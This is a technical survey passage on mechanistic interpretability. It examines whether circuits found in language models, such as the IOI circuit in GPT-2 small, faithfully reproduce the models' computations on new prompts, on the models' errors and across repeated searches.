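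The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features form a lookup table. Four activate on the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and write the final answer directly. The other four activate when one of the pairs matches. In the real network, nothing writes the answer once the second-layer neuron is removed. A simpler transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, recovered the second step.

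The training objective encourages the shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little to the penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty is commonly the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. A feature that writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each therefore has a penalty of $\sqrt{4}=2$, while four separate features would have a total penalty of 4.

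Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer version had no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder produced different explanations of how the model predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence. The single-layer circuit included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing this feature changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it pushed the model towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer circuit had no corresponding feature and looked like pure memorisation. But nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and the post acknowledges that the cross-layer explanation could be the correct one.

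A commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than +1 and −1. The reply was that two networks could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so new inputs would not always expose a false explanation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but it does to anyone who wants to know whether a model works through intermediate steps or looks up the answer.

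Olah (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, suggests a way to measure such differences. A transcoder learns to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one pattern of inputs appears often in the training data, the transcoder memorises it, although the network processes it like any other. The transcoder's outputs on that pattern look correct, but their derivatives are wrong because each output also depends on the other inputs in the pattern, while in the network it depends only on its own input. Penalising the difference between the two sets of derivatives removed the memorised feature. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, where several concepts share the same neurons and blur the derivatives.

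### Retraining the model around a circuit

Another way to get a small circuit is to change the model itself. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alternates between cutting the least important edges and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to restore the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and the model's perplexity on unrelated text rises by no more than 5%. Across four tasks and eight models, this gave smaller circuits than a standard search on the unmodified weights in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

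The adapter could relearn the task through the edges left after pruning, so Senthil Kumar trains it on KL divergence from the original model instead of on the correct answers. He notes, however, that this constrains the model's outputs but not its internals. The resulting circuits therefore need a separate check against the unmodified model.

The circuits chose the same answer as the unmodified model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. When a standard search on the original weights was allowed to select a larger circuit, it typically included all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set containing as many edges as the condensed circuit. So the retraining mostly concentrates the task in connections that already mattered, though those connections could carry a different computation after their weights have changed.

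For IOI in GPT-2 small, the pruned circuits can be compared with the 26 heads whose roles Wang and colleagues identified. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. The standard search needed 61 heads for similar accuracy and found 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit contains none of the previous token heads, and Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

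Senthil Kumar then tested whether the heads play the roles that Wang and colleagues described. The test replaces the signal from the S-inhibition heads with the signal from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as their account predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the standard circuit and 64.5% for the unmodified GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit fits the account best, but GPT-2 small evidently has other ways to reach the answer when these heads carry the wrong signal. On this measure, the larger standard circuit describes GPT-2 small better than the condensed circuit does.

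## Testing circuits on new prompts and on the model's errors

A circuit whose nodes have changed roles can still answer every pruning prompt correctly. But if it follows a different rule from the original model, the two may give different answers on other prompts. Drori's pronoun experiment in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* is the clearest example, because the task is small enough to list every rule consistent with the pruning prompts.

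### Two rules for one pronoun

In the simplified IOI task, the correct pronoun matches the first name's gender. The prompts Drori used for pruning always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | her | her |
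| Male | Female | him | him |
| Female | Female | her | him |
| Male | Male | him | her |

The two rules agree on every pruning prompt and disagree on every same-gender prompt. Two more rules fit the pruning prompts. They give the same answers in the first two rows, but in the last two, one always answers "her" and the other always answers "him".

Drori tested the model with 3,072 residual channels, counting only the probabilities of "him" and "her". The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones. He then ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. His histogram shows a large spike near zero, but he gives no count.

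A probability near zero for the correct pronoun is worse than one near 0.5, which a circuit would give if it had merely lost the information about the names. These circuits gave nearly all the probability to the wrong pronoun, as they would if they were using the second name.

Drori concludes that the original model must have been matching the first name. It can't have relied on the second name alone, or it would have failed on same-gender prompts too. But the drop from 0.89 to 0.81 could reflect a weaker influence from the second name. If so, the search may have isolated a real but minor part of the model's computation and made it the circuit's whole mechanism.

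Drori also repeated the experiment with frozen layer-normalisation scales, which prevent a small circuit from amplifying the few signals it keeps. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender prompts than those from the standard search in the 3,072-channel model but worse in the 1,024-channel model, which surprised him. He tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs. A lucky or unlucky choice could therefore have affected every run, which makes the experiment closer to a single comparison per model than to a hundred.

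### The worst prompts within a task

Circuits can also fail on the kind of prompts used to find them, and an average score can hide these failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases for three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the war-dates circuit, and a circuit in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts for resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all one million pairs.

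The result depends heavily on the replacement prompts. Earlier tests of the IOI circuit used replacements with the same place and object as the original sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso first allowed any replacement, then repeated the test with replacements that kept the same place and object.

| Task | Average KL, any replacement | Highest KL, any replacement | Average KL, matched | Highest KL, matched |
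|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| War dates | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

They defend the harsher test by arguing that the place and the object play no role in Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, so changing them should be harmless. In the worst pair, the components outside the circuit carried values from a sentence about a drink in a garden. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit outputs "them".

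The matched test is closer to how researchers found these circuits, and the circuits do much better on it on average. But the worst IOI case is still about 15 standard deviations above the average. In most of the ten worst cases, the circuit confidently predicts the giver's name while the model predicts the correct one. The war-dates circuit performs well even in its ten worst matched cases, where its most likely answers are all valid later years.

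Many of the worst IOI sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is a guess, because the dataset has only eight objects and four of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test involve a basketball. The evidence better supports the claim that the object affects how well the circuit matches the model.

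Finding rare failures takes a lot of prompts. If a circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, a test set of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no failures at all. Sampling can't guarantee that the worst prompt is included, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work out how many prompts are enough to put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence. They sort the $n$ measured values and take the one at position $(p+\epsilon)n$, slightly above the percentile of interest, $p$. This value is at least as large as the true percentile unless $(p+\epsilon)n$ or more of the prompts fall below that percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that. For the 99th percentile, with $\epsilon=0.005$ and 95% confidence, they need 1,049 independent prompts. For the 99.9th percentile, with $\epsilon=0.0005$ and 99.9% confidence, they need 31,236.

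A bad score on a single prompt can also be an artefact of normalisation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a common score that divides the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's by the size of the model's effect. If the model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, the gap of 0.20 gives a score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the same gap gives a score of 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts where the model's effect was close to zero. KL divergence has no such denominator, so normalisation doesn't explain the IOI circuit's failures.

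### Changing the set of examples

Another worry is that a search may depend on exactly which examples the researcher happened to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. They delete each example at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run the search on whatever remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A node or edge enters the final circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. Its place in the circuit then provably survives any

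$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions in the example set.

The experiments on image classifiers used 50 images per class, with $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. This gives $r=1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. The experiments on GPT-2 small used 100 prompts per task and reached values of $r$ as high as 59, but that required $p_{\text{del}}=0.99$, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

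The method removes many unstable components. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the ordinary circuit's 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on shifted images, such as familiar objects in unusual settings, the certified circuits usually overlapped more with their original versions than the uncertified ones did.

They also report that certified circuits generalise better, but this result is based on accuracy, not agreement with the model. The table gives the best accuracy at any circuit size for ResNet-101, an image classifier.

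| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

If the certified circuits are right on 93% of the unusual images and the model on 20%, the circuits and the model must give different answers on at least 73% of them. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, they must differ on at least 87%. These circuits therefore don't explain what the model does with such images, most of which it misclassifies.

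The high accuracy is also less impressive because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%.

Stability also does not show that a circuit follows the right rule. Suppose a search on Drori's opposite-gender prompts consistently selected nodes that use the second name. Those nodes could be certified, which would guarantee that even adding $r$ same-gender prompts could not remove them.

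### Prompts the model gets wrong

A model's mistakes are another good test, because a circuit can't reproduce them just by being good at the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of circuits and models separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. For IOI, it considers only the two names in the sentence, so an error means choosing the giver over the recipient. GPT-2 small made 884 such errors on 100,000 prompts.

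The table shows how often each circuit, under mean ablation, gave the same answer as GPT-2 small. The last column covers only the correctly answered prompts that Zhang and colleagues paired with an error the model made with about equal confidence.

| Circuit | Size | Model right | Model wrong | Model right, matched confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' manual circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
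| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| Hanna and colleagues' method | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues' method | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

With two possible answers, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they tend to give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. The three automated methods searched for circuits with low KL divergence from the model and didn't reward correct answers, so the problem isn't limited to searches on task loss.

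An overall agreement score would barely show the problem. The model errs on only 0.9% of the prompts, so the manual circuit agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1%.

One possible explanation is that errors are too rare to influence the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ACDC by giving errors half the weight in the KL score. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate above, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers per 100,000 prompts. A search with equal numbers of errors and correct prompts gave a similar trade-off, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

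The rarity of errors also can't explain the results on tasks where the model makes many of them. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, got 38.4% of the search examples wrong on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another possible explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can easily flip. The last column of the table controls for this by including only correct answers matched to the errors for confidence. Matching narrows the gap, especially for Hanna and colleagues' method, but a large gap remains for every IOI circuit. Close calls explain more of the gap on the science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the full model on 80.0% of all correct answers but on only 46.7% of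 those matched for confidence, which is lower than its 54.9% on errors.

A circuit can reproduce the model's errors and correct answers at similar rates and still often differ from the model. On the Python documentation task, the circuit from Hanna and colleagues' method reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. It has no bias towards the right answer, but it differs from the model on about a third of all prompts.

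### Restoring the missing errors

To find out what the manual IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues added parts back. There were 3,574 candidates, each one attention head at one position in the sentence. A greedy search rewarded agreement with the model on its errors, and penalised both extra parts and lost agreement on prompts it answered correctly. The search added 63 parts.

The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. On prompts that the model answered correctly, agreement with the model fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the preset limit of 0.5.

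Making a circuit worse can easily make it reproduce more errors, so this result needs controls. Zhang and colleagues added a constant bias towards the giver's name to the original circuit, large enough to cause the same loss on correct prompts. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%. The chosen additions therefore contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

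The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors than the original does, and Zhang and colleagues found that the main route to these errors starts at the object being given. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Some of the restored heads read the word "bone" and change the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the giver. Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

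They then replaced what the restored heads had read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". This swap corrected the model's answer in 107 cases. When they repeated it with the S-inhibition signal held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through that signal.

In a second route, five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the recipient's name, making it harder to retrieve. Inserting the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

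The object had also mattered in the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, though they used a different ablation and mostly prompts that the model gets right. Together, the two studies are good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the object when it predicts a name, although the published account of the circuit gives the object no role.

Whether a circuit should include such parts depends on what it is meant to explain. The 63 additions more than triple the number of parts in the circuit, and they account for errors on fewer than 1% of prompts. A researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name could reasonably leave them out, but one who claims to explain its behaviour on IOI sentences needs them, because the errors occur on the same sentence templates as the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues present reproducing the model's errors as necessary but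 not sufficient for a full explanation.

### What a failure shows

A circuit's failure on a new prompt counts against it only if the prompt makes the original model do what the circuit is supposed to explain. Drori's same-gender prompts meet this condition because the task is the same and the model usually completes them correctly. Other changes that look just as minor can make the model use different parts of its network.

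Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template, that shared almost no edges. A circuit from one group could easily fail on the other group's sentences even if it was right about its own template. They found the same dependence on templates in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, for the tasks of closing strings and choosing between "else" and "elif". Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the increase may only mean that each part of the model was used for more tasks.

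Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in countless ways. This may be too pessimistic, since circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that such circuits often worked on each other's inputs. Researchers should therefore state which templates a circuit covers and test whether it also works on others.

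To check whether new prompts are within a circuit's scope, researchers can measure how much the original model uses the circuit on them. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 language models. They identified the 1% of each model's MLP neurons that mattered most for sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and then gave the models the same sums in words.

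| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Overlap here is the number of neurons two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. On individual sums, models that barely used the digit circuit were almost always wrong. When they used it more, they were right more often, but not reliably. If the digit circuit failed on Italian sums, that would be little evidence of how the model adds digits, because the model itself gets most of those sums wrong and relies on other neurons for them. De Varda and colleagues caution that they identified which neurons the models use, not what those neurons compute.

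A circuit can also fail because the search method didn't find the right components. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives an example from IOI in which a standard method, run on a single prompt, found a circuit that failed on that same prompt. Small circuits that the method found on paraphrases of the prompt did recover the model's performance on it. After a failure, researchers should therefore run the search again on the new prompts. If the new circuit works and contains the old one plus a few extra parts, the old circuit was incomplete. If the new circuit works but has little in common with the old one, and neither works on the other's prompts, the model probably uses a different mechanism on the new prompts.

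### Passing for the wrong reason

A circuit can also get new prompts right in a way unrelated to the model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which the IOI circuit should fail if the usual summary of it is correct. According to that summary, the circuit finds the names, discards any that are repeated and outputs what is left. One version of the prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names are repeated and nothing is left to output. In another version, "Mary" appears three times.

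| Prompts | Logit difference, GPT-2 small | Logit difference, circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit was almost always right, so its generalisation would have looked excellent on a test of accuracy. But as the prompts got harder for the model, the circuit's logit difference barely changed, and on the hardest prompts it was more than two and a half times the model's.

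The circuit answers correctly because of the ablation. It keeps the paths that mark the second "John" as a repeated name, but not the matching paths for "Mary", because "Mary" was never repeated in the original prompts. With the paths for "Mary" mean-ablated, the circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", so it always suppresses "John", which is the correct name to suppress. One of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the intact model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

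Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits used the same 26 heads as the original, with 10 extra edges when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times. The extra edges brought the ratios to 0.77 and 0.78, so the new circuits did somewhat worse than the model, whereas the original circuit had done better. The original circuit therefore had the right heads, but the three-step summary of what they do was too simple.

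Comparing the circuit with the model exposed this artefact, but even perfect agreement excludes only rules that would have given different answers on the prompts tested. The lookup table in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* matched the toy network on every input, so no new prompt could have exposed it.

### Designing prompts that separate rival rules

A good way to design test prompts is to first list what the pruning prompts have in common. In Drori's task, the names always have opposite genders, come from a list of ten and appear in a fixed order. Each regularity suggests an alternative to the proposed rule, such as using the second name or memorising the ten names. The researcher then looks for prompts on which the alternative and the proposed rule give different answers. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish a rule based on the first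 name from one based on the second, and unfamiliar names distinguish memorisation from a general ability to recognise a name's gender.

A researcher can test a proposed rule against each rival rule with one kind of prompt, chosen so that the two rules disagree. Ten rivals therefore require at most ten kinds of prompt, rather than every combination of features.

The details a circuit leaves out can also suggest rival explanations. Drori's circuit for the simpler pronoun task reads equally from every position, while the head in the original model attends mostly to the name. A prompt with two names, such as "when mia was at the park with leo, she", might distinguish them. The circuit would average a female signal and a male one, so it should give "she" and "he" similar probabilities. The original model should still favor "she" if its head attends mainly to Mia. The researcher should check the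 attention pattern first, because the prompt won't distinguish the two if the head attends equally to both names.

The original model should be tested on the new prompts before the circuit is. If the model doesn't do the task on them, the circuit's answers don't show how the model does it. If it does, the circuit should be scored on its agreement with the model, separately for each kind of prompt and for the model's correct and incorrect answers. A single average can hide a wrong rule. In Drori's test, a circuit that answers "her" to every same-gender prompt would average 0.5, the same as one that favors neither pronoun. Separate scores of 1 for two female names and 0 for two male names would reveal the rule. For tasks with more than two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues also suggest reporting how often the circuit makes a different mistake from the model's.

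This method tests only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Random sampling can help reveal others. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped their results by the words in each template, this drew attention to the object, which someone working from the published account of IOI would have had no reason to vary. The next step is to change such a feature alone, for example by replacing "bone" with "snack", and see whether the model and the circuit respond in the same way.

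Prompts that a circuit failed on can no longer test it once they are added to the pruning set to repair it. For Drori's task, adding same-gender prompts would rule out the opposite-of-second-name rule, but the repaired circuit would then need to be tested on new prompts that target the rival rules still consistent with the larger set.

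## Different circuits for the same task

New prompts can rule out a circuit that follows the wrong rule, but several different circuits may perform well on every prompt that anyone tries. In a tiny network, a researcher can count them by testing every possible subcircuit. In a larger network, the researcher can repeat the search and check whether it finds the same edges each time.

### Listing every subcircuit of a tiny network

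*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses the term non-identifiability for cases where the data can't single out one explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the most systematic demonstration comes from very small networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn true/false inputs into a true/false output. The researchers listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's outputs with zero error, a single circuit could be read as several different sequences of logic gates, and several algorithms passed the same causal test. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

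A LessWrong series on logic-gate networks, whose fourth part is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, examines a network that has learned XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output, which gives it 10 edges and therefore 1,024 edge masks. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so there are only 16 ways to answer them all, an average of 64 masks for each. Several choices of neurons gave all four correct answers, and each choice worked with several sets of edges. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow them to one, because some circuits had the same number of edges but different wiring.

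The next experiments in the series compared the two best candidates, circuits 34 and 44, to try to distinguish them. On noisy inputs, circuit 34 agreed with the network's yes/no answers more often, although circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely on one of the four inputs. Testing inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10, didn't distinguish the two circuits.

Interventions helped a little in choosing between the two candidate circuits. The researchers changed the value of a neuron shared by the circuit and the network, then compared how their outputs changed. With ordinary values, circuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons' response flattens out at both ends. Changing neurons *outside* the circuit to other ordinary values had little effect on the network's answer, as expected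 if those neurons are irrelevant, but extreme values made both candidates fail. Circuit 34 had the better average over the four tests, but the gap was too small to convince the researchers, so they turned to counterfactual comparisons in the fourth part.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Nobody can list all the circuits in a pretrained language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of its neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with questions that take two steps to answer. One question requires going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar.

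For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced only their values with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, Simba, above Scar, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Smallest subset that changed it | Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it |
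|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

So even within a group of 12, there is often more than one way to change the answer. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller change is enough to overturn a smaller lead. Similarly, a more lenient threshold for a circuit's loss or accuracy probably admits more circuits.

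These experiments don't identify complete circuits. Part of the effect also came from disruption alone, since values from an unrelated two-step question substantially lowered the right answer's lead too.

### Searching for circuits with few edges in common

Repeating a search usually gives circuits that overlap somewhat. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for circuits that overlap as little as possible. It starts from Yu and colleagues' method, which learns a switch for every edge, and adds a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Suppose the model has $N$ edges, $R$ is the set of those already used, and $q_e$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the search favours keeping edge $e$. The penalty is then

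$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\sum_{e\in R}q_e}{N}.$$

The search adds this to its existing terms, which reward good performance, few edges and failure of the model when the circuit is removed.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt. The two circuits contained 2,351 distinct edges and shared 96 of them, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper calls this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Across nine tasks and task variants, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

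The criterion here is accuracy under zero ablation. A circuit passes on a prompt if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so 51% against 49% counts as much as 99% against 1%. The researchers also kept only prompts that GPT-2 small gets right. A circuit can pass this test without matching the model's confidence or its internal activations.

Even without the penalty, the edges varied a lot between runs. Twenty searches from different random starting points gave IOI circuits with an average of 987 edges. Together the circuits used 6,560 edges, of which only 20 appeared in every circuit. Counting only edges that appear in every circuit is a strict measure of agreement, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all twenty. Two circuits from different starting points had an overlap of 18.5%, about twelve times the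 overlap expected by chance, so the search clearly selects some edges more often than others, but it can find a circuit without most of them.

The loss function also affects how much the runs agree. The same paper repeated Bhaskar and colleagues' search with two different losses and compared every pair of circuits. On IOI, the lowest overlap between any two was 34.0% with KL divergence and 6.4% with cross-entropy on the answer. On the Python documentation task, the figures were 34.4% and 10.9%. The paper suggests that matching the model's whole output distribution forces the search to keep more of the same edges. The KL circuits were also larger and less accurate on both tasks, so the choice of loss affects more than how much the runs agree.

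### A circuit with three edges

The researchers then looked for a small core that all good IOI circuits might need. They started with 11 edges shared by the circuits they had found and tested smaller and smaller subsets. They found three edges that produced the right name on 86.7% of prompts. These edges form a single path from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output.

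In the intact model, this head is one of Wang and colleagues' *negative* name movers. It makes the model less likely to predict the correct name, but the circuit needs it to do the opposite.

The missing edges suggest how the circuit could still produce the right answer. It leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head attends equally to every token, like the one in Drori's pronoun circuit. In an IOI prompt, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to would lower the wrong name's logit twice as much. Suppose the prompt has 15 tokens and the head would lower a name's logit by 3 if it gave that name all its attention. It then lowers "John" by 0.4 and "Mary" by 0.2, which gives "Mary" an advantage of 0.2. If "John" is the only alternative, "Mary" has a probability of only 55%, but the answer still counts as correct.

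If this explanation is right, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, using a head that works against the right answer in the intact model. But it doesn't explain why removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also tested whether IOI circuits need this path. Removing the three edges from the circuits they had found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the edges failed to reach 80%. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges, and they conclude that no edge is indispensable.

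Splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, though. In one half the answer is always the first name, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could get every prompt in its half right by using the names' positions, without detecting which name is repeated. To show that these circuits perform IOI, the researchers would have to test each one on the other half.

### The mathematical argument

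*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap can agree. It assumes that each kept edge adds its own fixed contribution $J_e(x)$ to the logits on prompt $x$, so that the output of a circuit $C$ is approximately

$$z_C(x)\approx z_0(x)+\sum_{e\in C}J_e(x),$$

where $z_0(x)$ is the output of a reference run. Two circuits then give nearly the same output whenever their sums are nearly equal.

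To show that such pairs exist, the proof divides the possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell. Suppose the model has $N$ edges and each circuit keeps $s$ of them, no contribution is larger than $B$, and the circuits have to agree on $D$ numbers (the number of prompts times the number of logits compared). A pair must exist if

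$$\binom{N}{s}>\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}.$$

A stricter version of this condition guarantees a pair of circuits with little overlap. The last step uses the model's margin, which is the gap between the logits of its top two answers. If a circuit changes every logit by less than half the margin, the top answer stays the same.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out layer normalisation, which makes one edge's contribution depend on the others, and it treats the rest of the computation as approximately linear. It also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. It assumes that they agree with the model, and without that assumption both could be wrong in the same way.

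The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and each MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. If one number describes the output on each prompt and can fall into 101 cells, 24 prompts give about $2^{160}$ cells. Matching circuits could still exist, but the theorem would no longer guarantee them. The full graph has many more edges and so allows more prompts, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The theorem makes the experimental results less surprising, but it doesn't show that the circuits in those experiments are genuine mechanisms.

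### Circuits for common and rare words

Low overlap between circuits doesn't necessarily mean they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target word. The rule is always the same, but the prompts vary in how common their words were in the training data.

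The study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. It used three fresh sets of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. To test whether the differences between bands matter, the study took the edges shared by all five conditions as a core, added the edges found for only one band, and compared how much these raised accuracy on that band and on the others.

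| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on other conditions, as a share of the gain on the edges' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model processes rare words differently.

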